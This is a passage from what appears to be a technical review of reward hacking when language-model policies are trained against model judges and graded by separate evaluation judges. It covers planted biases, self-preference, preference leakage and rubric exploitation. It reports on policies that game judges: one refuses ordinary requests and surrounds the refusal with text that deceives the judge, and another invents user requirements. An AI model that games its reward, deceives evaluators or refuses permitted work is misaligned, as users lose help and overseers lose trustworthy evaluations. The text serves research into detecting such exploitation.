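Yang and colleagues trained policies from a later generation of the same model family, Qwen, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the evaluation judge. Their largest policy, with eight billion parameters, is the one whose HealthBench-Hard scores of 72 and at most 31.2 per cent appeared at the beginning. Both judges' scores rose until the evaluation judge's peaked near step 240, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. The evaluation judge scored the policy lower at step 600 than at step 240.

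The decline in science was much steeper. On 368 ResearchQA questions not used in training, the evaluation judge's score fell by 21.5 points, from 67.5 per cent near step 200 to about 46 per cent at step 600. At step 600 the training judge marked 89.5 per cent of the criteria as met. It wrongly credited 43.4 per cent of the criteria and wrongly rejected only 0.1 per cent, so nearly all its errors favoured the policy. Every late answer also ran into the length limit, and anyone who reads the answers can see that they had deteriorated, so the evaluation judge is unlikely to have merely become stricter.

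*Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. All 16 answers to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. If half the criteria are removed each time, a tidy opening summary earns credit for good organisation in only about half the steps, while an answer that is better in many respects keeps an advantage whichever criteria remain. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout leaves the average advantages in the same proportions and only adds noise, mostly to answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method might work and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

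| Evaluation judge's score (%) | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout, best checkpoint | 31.2 | 67.5 |
| No dropout, average of steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| Half the criteria dropped, best checkpoint | 31.5 | 69.8 |
| Half the criteria dropped, average of steps 400–600 | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Dropout therefore recovered about 2 points in medicine and 7 in science late in training. The peaks were similar with and without it, and the science policy trained with dropout still fell by 16.4 points. Stopping at the right time would have helped more: without dropout, the best science checkpoint scored 10 points higher than the late average with dropout. (A best score is partly luck, but luck could hardly account for 10 points.)

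The gain in medicine is uncertain because most settings had only one run. Yang and colleagues did two medical runs of the four-billion-parameter policy with half the criteria dropped, and these scored 26.2 and 23.1 per cent. The run without dropout scored 23.2, so one dropout run shows a gain of 3 points and the other shows none. Yang and colleagues use the higher-scoring run to compare dropout with no dropout, but the lower-scoring one to compare dropout with a variant that drops similar criteria together. The variant then appears 2.8 points better, though it was 1.1 points worse in the earlier runs of the two methods. The science result is more convincing because all six dropout runs, across three policy sizes, scored at least 2 points higher than the corresponding run without dropout.

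### When policies found planted biases

In experiments on natural biases, nobody knows in advance what the training judge gets wrong. Wang and colleagues removed this uncertainty by adding a bonus to the training score for answers that contain a planted feature. In their environment, CHERRL, one model, Qwen3.5-27B, both grades answers and detects the feature. The bonus is 0.5, and the grade without it serves as the evaluation score. If the training and evaluation scores diverge, the bonus is the only possible cause.

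They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the gap between the scores and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature had both reached their thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common starting step. The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. This is the odds of finding the feature in successful answers divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones, so a value below 1 means that the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

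| Planted preference | Task | Start of exploitation (step) | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instruction following | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed output format | Instruction following | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 478 | 0.53 |
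| Phrases of blessing | Instruction following | never | – |
| Fixed output format | HealthBench | never | – |

Within each task, policies learned a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers, because ordinary training makes such a feature more common and gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus. Self-praise initially went with poor answers, so it became rarer as answers began to improve. Six runs are not many, but the pattern is plausible, and it held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

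The policies also differed in how quickly they exploited a feature after finding it. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40 points more common within 100 steps. The output format spread more slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the format in only 66 per cent of attempts and each of the others in at least 95 per cent. Because the format was hard to learn, it is also hard to date when the policy began using it, and estimates range from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold.

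A team that stopped checking at step 400 would have found nothing wrong in either of the self-praise runs. Two judges that agree halfway through training may disagree later, so a result that shows no problem applies only to the amount of training the team has tested.

### What the second judge costs

The evaluation judge can be much more expensive than the training judge because it grades far fewer answers. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge graded about a million answers: 16 for each of about 12,500 prompts, repeated five times. An evaluation with one answer to each of 300 prompts at 20 checkpoints has only 6,000 answers to grade. Yang and colleagues report that their evaluation judge cost 20 times as much as their training judge. At that ratio, one evaluation judge would add about 12 per cent to the grading bill of such a run, and a panel of three would add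 about 36 per cent. Using the evaluation judge for the rewards as well would multiply the bill by 20.

Wang and colleagues tested a cheaper alternative, a language-model agent that searches the training logs for signs of exploitation. It can read the prompts, rubrics, answers and training scores, but not a second judge's grades. The better version dated the exploitation to within 16 steps of the reference date in five of the six runs. In the sixth, which involved the output format, it was 82 steps late. Each search cost about five cents. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A team could use such an agent to decide when to pay for an evaluation judge.

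For short training runs, a separate judge may make little difference. Zhang and colleagues trained QUBRIC policies against three different judges and graded all of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The policy trained against Sonnet 4.6 itself scored 41.3 per cent on PLawBench, a test of legal reasoning, exactly the same as the policy trained against Qwen3-235B. If it had learned to exploit its judge, it should have scored higher. But this training lasted only 60 steps, and even the easiest planted bias in CHERRL took 68. (Steps are only roughly comparable between experiments.)

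### When to stop

The simplest use of the second curve is to return to the checkpoint where it peaked. A reasonable rule is to continue training until several checkpoints in a row, the number fixed in advance, have scored below the best one. Stopping at the first decline is too early, because scores fluctuate. In the medical run under the weak judge, the panel's score fell from 37.9 per cent at step 250 to 36.9 at step 300, then returned to 37.9 at step 350 before it declined for good.

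Using the evaluation judge to select a checkpoint means its scores are no longer strictly held out. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints still gives the policy far less opportunity to exploit the judge than training on a million of its rewards would. The selected checkpoint's score can still be partly luck, so the final score should come from new prompts.

### When a judge is retired

Companies regularly withdraw older models, so an evaluation judge can become unavailable in the middle of a project. This happened to Zhang and colleagues, who used Claude Sonnet 4 for the main QUBRIC results but had to use Sonnet 4.6 for later experiments. They regraded every policy in the later tables with the new judge, including the starting model, and warned readers not to compare scores between the old and new tables.

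| PLawBench score (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.0 | 37.1 |
| After QUBRIC training | 62.8 | 41.3 |
| Gain | 8.9 | 4.2 |

If Zhang and colleagues had regraded only the trained policy, it would have appeared almost 13 points worse than the starting model. Regrading both shows that the trained policy is still better, but by less than half the original margin. The size of an improvement therefore also depends on the judge, and a report should name the judge's exact version.

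The team can regrade only if it has kept the answers, because a new sample would add its own random variation. If the judge changes during training, the team should regrade the saved answers from every earlier checkpoint. Otherwise, the change could look like a sudden drop in quality. An open model that the team runs on its own machines avoids this problem because no company can withdraw it.

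## When the second judge has the same weaknesses as the first

A second judge can expose a training judge's mistake only if it does not make the same mistake. Suppose two judges each wrongly accept 10 per cent of bad answers. If their errors are independent, they will both accept the same bad answer 1 per cent of the time. If they have exactly the same weaknesses, they will accept the same 10 per cent, and the second judge will catch none of the bad answers that the first accepted.

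Most pairs of judges lie somewhere in between. If each accepts a share $p$ of the bad answers and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both accept is

$$p^2 + \rho\, p\,(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, that is 5.5 per cent.

After training, the policy has learned to write answers that the training judge accepts, so most of its bad answers are ones that judge has wrongly accepted. The evaluation judge also accepts a share $p + \rho(1-p)$ of these, where $p$ is the share of bad answers it accepted before training and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two judges' errors. If $p$ is 10 per cent, the share stays at 10 per cent when the errors are independent but rises to 55 per cent when the correlation is 0.5.

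Comparing the two judges' score curves does not reveal errors they share, because when both judges overrate a habit equally, both curves rise and the gap between them does not change.

### Preference leakage

Judges can share a weakness with a policy's training data as well as with each other. Developers often fine-tune a model, the student, on answers that a stronger model wrote. The student picks up the stronger model's style and formatting, and a judge related to that model may reward these features for their own sake. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, define this formally. Let $G$ be the model that generated the training data, $J$ a judge related to it, and $J'$ an unrelated judge that is equally good at assessing quality. Preference leakage occurs when the student's answers $y$ receive a higher average score $s$ from the related judge:

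$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_J(y) \mid G \sim J\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[s_{J'}(y) \mid G \not\sim J'\big].$$

Under this definition, a judge and a generator are related if they are the same model, if one was trained from the other or on its answers, or if both belong to the same family, such as OpenAI's GPT models.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, and then had the three large models judge the students against each other. For a pair of students, their leakage score compares each student's win rate under its own generator, $w_{\text{own}}$, with its win rate under the other student's generator, $w_{\text{other}}$. It is the average over both students of

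$$\frac{w_{\text{own}} - \bar{w}}{\bar{w}}, \qquad \bar{w} = \frac{w_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{other}}}{2}.$$

If the students are equally good, a score of 24 per cent means that each wins 62 per cent of comparisons when its own generator judges and 38 per cent when the other generator does.

| Relation of the judge to the data generator | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3 |
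| Generator trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9 |
| Same family, older series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8 |

These results are for student models with seven billion parameters, trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini. The effect was nearly as strong when the judge's preferences passed through an intermediate model. The low score for older related models is harder to interpret because they are also weaker judges, and random verdicts pull every win rate towards 50 per cent.

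For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the leakage score was close to zero even though each judge was grading its own student, possibly because the two models favour similar features. The score measures only how far the judges differ, so it cannot detect a preference they share.

It also cannot show which judge is right. To test that, Li and colleagues used human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly favoured its student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured the other model. Correcting its scores using a separate held-out set reduced the difference to 7.3 points, but changing the prompt did not help.

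The effect was much weaker, at 5.2 per cent, when the large models supplied only preferences between answers for training the student by direct preference optimisation. This setup is closer to training against a judge, though reinforcement learning usually optimises for longer. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so hiding the author's name does not remove the bias. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style roughly halved the bias for the GPT-4o and Gemini students, from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

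### Judges that grade their own answers with a rubric

A rubric might prevent such favouritism, since the judge only decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* with 12 models from five families, each of which graded answers from all 12. They began with criteria that a program can check, namely instructions such as "no commas" in IFEval and the tests that code must pass in LiveCodeBench.

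The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had actually failed, and measured how often the judge marked them as met. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for unrelated models' answers. A judge that passes 15 per cent of its own failures and 10 per cent of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5, meaning it is 50 per cent more likely to pass a failure when the answer is its own.

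On LiveCodeBench, six of the 12 judges had ratios above 1.5. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, partly because it made so few mistakes, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct. On IFEval, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and Pombal and colleagues found a statistically significant bias in just two judges.

A strong model's bugs are harder to spot, which could make it appear to favour itself when it grades its own code. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by how many mistakes all 12 judges made on them. Within most of these groups, GPT-5 still passed its own failures 7 to 15 times as often as those of unrelated models. The cause could be favouritism, or GPT-5 may misread a problem when it writes the code and misread it again when it grades, but the effect on the evaluation is the same.

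HealthBench has no program that checks whether a verdict is correct, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large models, one from each family, as the reference. After they corrected for each judge's general leniency, the smallest Gemma model overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by 4.6. The smallest Gemma model also overrated the two larger Gemma models, by 5.8 and 8.5 points. The Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their family. These figures probably understate the bias, because the reference panel included a member of every family.

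Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. It was also stronger for criteria that describe faults. A medical assistant that grades its own reply to the parent of a feverish baby is therefore most likely to overrate how clearly the reply states the urgent referral.

### Separating family preference from quality

A Qwen judge that often picks Qwen's answers may be biased, or Qwen's answers may be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations by having every judge grade every pair of candidates. They used four open model families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, and collected 9,312 verdicts on 194 prompts. No judge graded its own answers, but each graded answers from another model in its family.

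Let $P(j,c)$ be the share of comparisons that judge family $j$ awards to candidate family $c$. It can be written as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc},$$

where $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ the extra support it gets from this particular judge. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other candidates mixes the two terms. By that measure, Qwen's bias is 16 points and Yi's is slightly negative, mainly because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Awuni and colleagues instead keep the candidate fixed and compare judges, so that $b_c$ cancels.

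| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge (%) | Average support from the other judges (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |

(The last row does not subtract exactly because of rounding.) A judge might still favour its own family because it is better at recognising that family's real strengths. Two people judged 400 pairs without knowing which model had written what, and agreed on a verdict for 266 of them. When Awuni and colleagues added these verdicts to their statistical model, the estimated family effect hardly changed. The human labels are noisy, but they provide no evidence that quality explains the preference.

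Familiarity may explain part of the judges' preference for text from related models. Each judge assigned the tokens in that text about twice the probability it gave to tokens in other families' text. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated effect by 61 per cent. This does not prove that predictability causes the preference, since some other property could make an answer both more predictable to a judge and more likely to be favoured.

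A judge's preference for its own model family, if constant, cancels out when a team compares two checkpoints of the same policy. It matters when the team compares its policy with another company's model, or when fine-tuning makes the policy write more like the judge's family. Training on answers from another model in that family can have this effect.

### A policy that deceived its evaluation judge

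The most troubling evidence comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026). They studied whether a training judge that reasons before scoring produces better policies than one that scores directly.

Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the evaluation judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they used these scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the non-reasoning judges to predict the scores. They trained the reasoning judges first to imitate the evaluation judge's written reasoning and scores, and then with a reward for predicting the scores accurately. Next, they trained three policies, with four to eight billion parameters, against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and tested the policies on 1,000 prompts kept out of training.

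Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while the evaluation judge's score rose and then fell. Larger training judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

Both scores kept rising with reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters. The evaluation judge's score rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. These runs would have passed under the procedure in the previous section.

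Liu and colleagues read over 100 answers from one Llama policy with eight billion parameters. All were useless and used the same strategy. The policy declined ordinary requests and surrounded its refusal with text that misled the judge about what the user was allowed to ask and how good the reply was. Liu and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in early tests and had already warned against such tricks in the judge's instructions. Several further changes to the instructions also failed to stop it.

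The deception also worked on a judge that had not been used in training. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same Llama policy won 89.6 per cent of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2 per cent and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4. The test used different prompts and a different judge from training, and it compared pairs of answers instead of scoring each one separately. But on the benchmark's harder prompts, the policy won only 39.1 per cent. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the hard prompts. Its answers added invented requirements to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as genuine and mark down the competing answer for ignoring them.

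### How far shared labels explain the deception

GPT-OSS-120B was not strictly held out, because its verdicts had shaped the judges that trained the policies. The obvious explanation is that the training judges inherited its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit a training judge could exploit GPT-OSS-120B too. Liu and colleagues ran several variants that help test this explanation. The table gives each training judge's agreement with the evaluation judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

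| Training judge | What it learned from the evaluation judge | Agreement | Evaluation judge's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Scores | 87.8 | Fell back |
| 14B, no reasoning | Scores, with rubrics it had written | 89.7 | Fell back |
| 4B, reasoning | Scores | 85.1 | Fell back |
| 4B, reasoning | Scores and written reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores | 86.0 | Fell back |
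| 8B, reasoning | Scores and written reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Shared scores alone therefore do not explain the result, since every training judge in the table learned from them. The experiments of Gao and colleagues support this, because their gold model had labelled the proxies' training data and still exposed the proxies' errors. Agreement on a fixed set of answers does not explain the result either, since the two 4B judges differ by less than one point in agreement, yet the policies trained against them fared very differently.

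The effect depended on the training judge having learned the evaluation judge's reasoning. A judge that reaches its scores in the same way probably has similar weaknesses, even on strange answers that no test set contains, so optimising against it is close to optimising against the evaluation judge. The effect was weaker when the reasoning was shorter or the training judge was smaller. Policies trained against a 1.7B judge that had learned the same reasoning received lower scores from the evaluation judge. An off-the-shelf Qwen3 model, used as a reasoning judge without this training, improved the policies very little.

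The policies also succeeded against GPT-4.1, which had supplied none of the scores or reasoning, so it must share some weaknesses with the model that did. But OpenAI made both models, so the result does not show that the policies would have succeeded against a judge from another company. A clearer test would train the small judges on one company's model and evaluate the policies with models from several others. Until someone does this, a team should avoid any evaluation judge whose scores, rubrics or reasoning helped to train the training judge.

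### Using a judge from another family

The simplest precaution is to take the two judges from different model families, as Yang and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini and Claude. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) initially used two judges from the same family, with Qwen3-8B for training and the larger Qwen3-32B for evaluation.

GEAR is a way of scoring rubrics that reduces the credit for one criterion when the answer fails another criterion that the first depends on. For example, an answer gets less credit for its use of evidence if its facts are wrong. When Qwen3-32B graded the answers, GEAR improved on ordinary weighted sums by an average of 6.8 points across two policies and three benchmarks.

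Lv and colleagues then evaluated the same policies with the benchmarks' own protocols, which used GPT-4.1 for medicine, Gemini for law and a specialised grading model for writing. The average gain was 6.0 points. It was 5.9 points when they replaced every Qwen model used to build and grade the rewards and repeated the training. People also compared 250 pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced each one, and they preferred GEAR's answer in 72.9 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties.

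The same-family judge thus exaggerated the gain by less than a point, if at all, since the grading protocols also changed and could explain the difference. This is reassuring for a comparison of two training methods, because both sets of policies learned from the same judge and any habit they shared would largely cancel out. The result is weaker evidence about whether either policy improved in absolute terms.

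Judges from different model families can still make the same errors. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers use similar data and train on each other's outputs. Some tricks also fool judges from several families, though not equally often. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports tests in which answers consisted of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 per cent of these empty answers, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 per cent and GPT-4o 14.6 per cent. Before training starts, a team can test candidate judges with known tricks like these and choose an evaluation judge that resists the ones that fool its training judge.

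### Majority and unanimous panels

The value of a panel of judges depends partly on how independent their opinions are. The table shows three judges that each accept 10 per cent of bad answers and reject 10 per cent of good ones. In the middle column, half of each judge's errors come from answers that mislead all three, and the rest are independent.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Error | Independent (%) | Half shared (%) | Fully shared (%) |
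|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two judges accept | Bad answers accepted | 2.8 | 5.8 | 10 |
| At least two judges accept | Good answers rejected | 2.8 | 5.8 | 10 |
| All three judges accept | Bad answers accepted | 0.1 | 5.0 | 10 |
| All three judges accept | Good answers rejected | 27.1 | 19.2 | 10 |

If the judges' errors are independent, requiring unanimity almost eliminates bad answers but also rejects more than a quarter of the good ones. When half the errors are shared, unanimity accepts almost as many bad answers as a majority vote does and still rejects far more good ones. Adding more judges with the same weakness would never bring the share of bad answers accepted below 5 per cent.

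The middle column may be closest to reality. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, carry only about two effective votes. The usual formula for the effective number of $n$ equally correlated votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

If the finding rests on this formula, the average correlation is about 0.44, close to the 0.47 that the middle column implies. Three such judges would be equivalent to 1.6 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.3. Adding a second and third judge therefore achieves almost half of the largest possible gain from using a panel.

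Pombal and colleagues found that on IFEval, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference and was at least as accurate as the individual judges, but some bias remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than the number of families.

The choice of panel members can also change who wins. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, panels in which one judge was related to one of the candidates gave a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5 per cent of comparisons. The order of the answers also affected all four judges. Swapping the answers changed 55.4 per cent of the panel's verdicts, and the judges chose the answer shown first 78 per cent of the time. If every judge sees the same order, a majority vote preserves this kind of bias, and adding judges does not remove it. Showing each pair in both orders removes most of it.

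The opposite rule, which counts a credit as false only when every judge rejects it, is useful when avoiding false alarms is important. Mahmoud and colleagues used it for their exploitation rate. The rule misses any trick that fools even one judge, so when the judges share weaknesses, a low rate is weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting them.

### Several judges during training

If a panel of judges evaluates better than a single judge, it might also be harder to exploit in training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this with RaRE, which combines two judges to produce the reward. They first trained the same four-billion-parameter policy against each of five judges separately. Its HealthBench score rose from 25.7 per cent to between 29.6 and 33.9 per cent, depending on the judge.

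Averaging the ratings of Gemini and DeepSeek did not help. A policy trained on the average scored 30.7 per cent, between the scores of policies trained with either judge alone. When the two ratings for an answer are far apart, RaRE replaces its reward with the average for the other answers to that prompt, so that the answer has no effect on the GRPO update. This raised the score to 34.7 per cent. The best version paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini, gave more weight to the more certain rating, and scored 36.4 per cent.

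The size of the gain is uncertain. On a subset of HealthBench, discarding the 5 per cent of answers with the largest disagreements raised the score from 31.4 to 33.0 per cent, but discarding only 2 per cent lowered it to 27.3. Such a large drop from a small change in the amount discarded suggests that scores vary considerably between training runs. The published error ranges for HealthBench do not include this variation, because they cover only the choice of prompts. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained each model five times for the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and RaRE's lead over the best single judge was 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

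GPT-4o-mini also judged the HealthBench evaluation, so it graded policies that it had helped to train. When GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regraded them, the ranking was similar and RaRE still came first.

Filtering out disagreements cannot correct an error that both judges make. Liu, Harrington and colleagues report how single judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek affected answer length, and all of them pushed the policy towards longer answers. The share of answers that reached a limit of 4,000 characters rose from 4 per cent before training to between 16 and 97 per cent afterwards. With a penalty for long answers, the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini almost never reached the limit and scored slightly higher, so the extra length was unnecessary. Two judges that both reward length agree on a long answer, so the filter leaves it in.

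The filter can also cancel a deserved penalty when the judges disagree, for example if only one of them notices dangerous advice. A team that trains with several judges still needs an evaluation judge that was not among them.

### Reading a sample of the answers

Anyone who read the Llama policy's answers would have seen that it was refusing harmless requests. Human graders make mistakes too, and the two annotators used by Awuni and colleagues agreed exactly on only two thirds of the pairs. But spotting an obvious failure takes much less precision than comparing two answers of similar quality.

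Finding a common trick also takes few readings. If a trick appears in a share $s$ of the answers, a random sample of $n$ answers contains at least one example with probability $1 - (1-s)^n$. For a 95 per cent chance of finding one, a reader has to read 29 answers if the trick appears in one out of ten, and 299 if it appears in one out of 100. When nearly every answer uses it, as with the Llama policy, a few are enough. A sudden rise in the evaluation judge's score, like the one after step 700, is a good reason to read some answers immediately.

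Human reviewers should see some of the answers that all the judges rated most highly. Teams often send them only the answers on which the judges disagree. Pombal and colleagues found that low agreement helps identify criteria prone to self-preference, but an answer that exploits a weakness shared by every judge gets a high score from all of them, so a sample of disagreements would miss it.

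## Testing whether the rubric itself has been exploited

Suppose an assistant gives the parent of the feverish baby the urgent-care advice, asks for the baby's age and temperature, and sets everything out clearly. It also adds a page on the causes of fever and gives the wrong dose of a medicine, but it still earns full marks on the three-criterion rubric. No criterion mentions doses or length, so every verdict is correct, and perfect judges would give the same marks.

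### Two verdicts on the same medical model

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in medical training that used their strong judge. They had the same three panel models compare answers from the final checkpoint and the starting model on 500 prompts, with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the final checkpoint on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when it did not.

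In the rubric-free comparison, each judge saw the question and both answers, rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions, and then gave an overall rating. The judges saw every pair in both orders.

| Dimension | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
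| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model improved only on completeness, the dimension closest to what its rubrics measure. On the 432 prompts where the same judges produced no tie either with the rubric or without it, the two methods chose the same answer 27.8 per cent of the time. Given how often each method favoured each model, the agreement expected by chance is 26.6 per cent. The kappa is therefore about 0.02, so the result with the rubric is almost no help in predicting the result without it.

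A stronger training judge reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. But even the science model trained with the strong judge won only 37.6 per cent of rubric-free comparisons with its starting model.

### What the rubrics reward

To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for these prompts by what they check. Presence criteria, which give credit for including something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Absence criteria, which concern errors and unwanted content, carried 8.6 per cent. The imbalance is understandable, because it is much easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer could mislead.

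During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest rise, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, was in criteria for safety disclaimers, many of which a model can satisfy with a stock sentence. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Mahmoud and colleagues then counted the factual claims in the answers to 200 prompts at eight checkpoints. They compared each prompt only with itself over time, because hard prompts tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors, which would hide the effect of training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from making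 more claims. They caution that these correlations do not establish that presence criteria caused the decline.

### Changing the reward to test the explanation

An experiment that changes the reward provides stronger evidence. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same seven-billion-parameter policy on the same collection of medical prompts, with a different training judge. They treat the usual rubric score as recall, $R$, the share of the wanted content that an answer covers. Their reward, FORK, adds precision, $P$, the share of the answer's sentences that are both factually correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. Several sentences that address the same criterion have to split the credit for it, so repetition earns little. The reward combines the two quantities as

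$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to recall.

A 20-sentence reply about the baby might meet every criterion with only six sentences that are necessary and correct, giving it a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.3. An eight-sentence reply, also with six necessary and correct sentences, might miss the criterion for good organisation, giving it a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.75. The ordinary rubric reward is higher for the long reply. With $\beta = 1$, the new reward is 0.46 for the long reply and 0.77 for the short one.

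The policy trained on recall alone won 10.6 per cent of rubric-free comparisons with the starting model. The policy trained with FORK won 68.0 per cent, covered about as much of the rubric, and wrote answers less than half as long. On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 22.1 to 74.1 per cent. These results support the view that the lack of penalties caused the harm. However, GPT-5.4 graded the comparisons using instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues wrote, which cover accuracy and conciseness, the same qualities that the new reward adds. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on the qualities being graded, although Ryu and colleagues report that the trained model also beat the starting model under other grading instructions.

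*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the source of the 10,900-character reply about a fever, attributes the problem more to adding up points. The researchers edited the starting model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the rubric reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changes it. A policy can therefore omit the key decision and more than recover the lost points by naming a few extra items, even though the rubric contains a criterion for that decision.

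They next grouped the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Making the answers 42 per cent shorter recovered almost none of it, so length alone does not explain the decline. Their full method also cancels a group's credit if the answer has a specified fault, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, compared with 54.1 before training. The lack of penalties and the ability to offset failures on some criteria with points from others both seem to matter, but together they leave more than half of the loss unexplained.

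A team can check a rubric for omissions before training starts. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) uses the category "Missing Criteria" when a prompt implies a checkable requirement that no criterion covers. It has a separate category, "Hackable", for rubrics that a policy can game. A review for omissions finds only the requirements that the reviewer thinks of, so it does not replace a test of the trained model.

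### Whether the rubric-free judges could be wrong

The judges in the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues had no prompt-specific rubric, but their instructions named the five dimensions and said that an answer which lists many items and gets several wrong should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. The factual correctness score depends on the number of errors, with one or two incorrect claims earning a 5 and three or four earning a 3. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with ten claims contains one error and earns a 5, while an answer with 30 contains three and earns a 3, although its claims are just as reliable. The conciseness and relevance scores also penalise the added material.

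The instructions could therefore explain part of the reversal, but probably not all of it, because the judges were free to decide how to weigh the dimensions in the overall rating, and model judges more often err by favouring long answers. The parent of a sick child also has reason to care about the number of errors, not just the rate.

Results from other judges are mixed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports how often two rubric-free judges preferred the starting model to one trained on rubrics:

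| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | GPT-5.6-luna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
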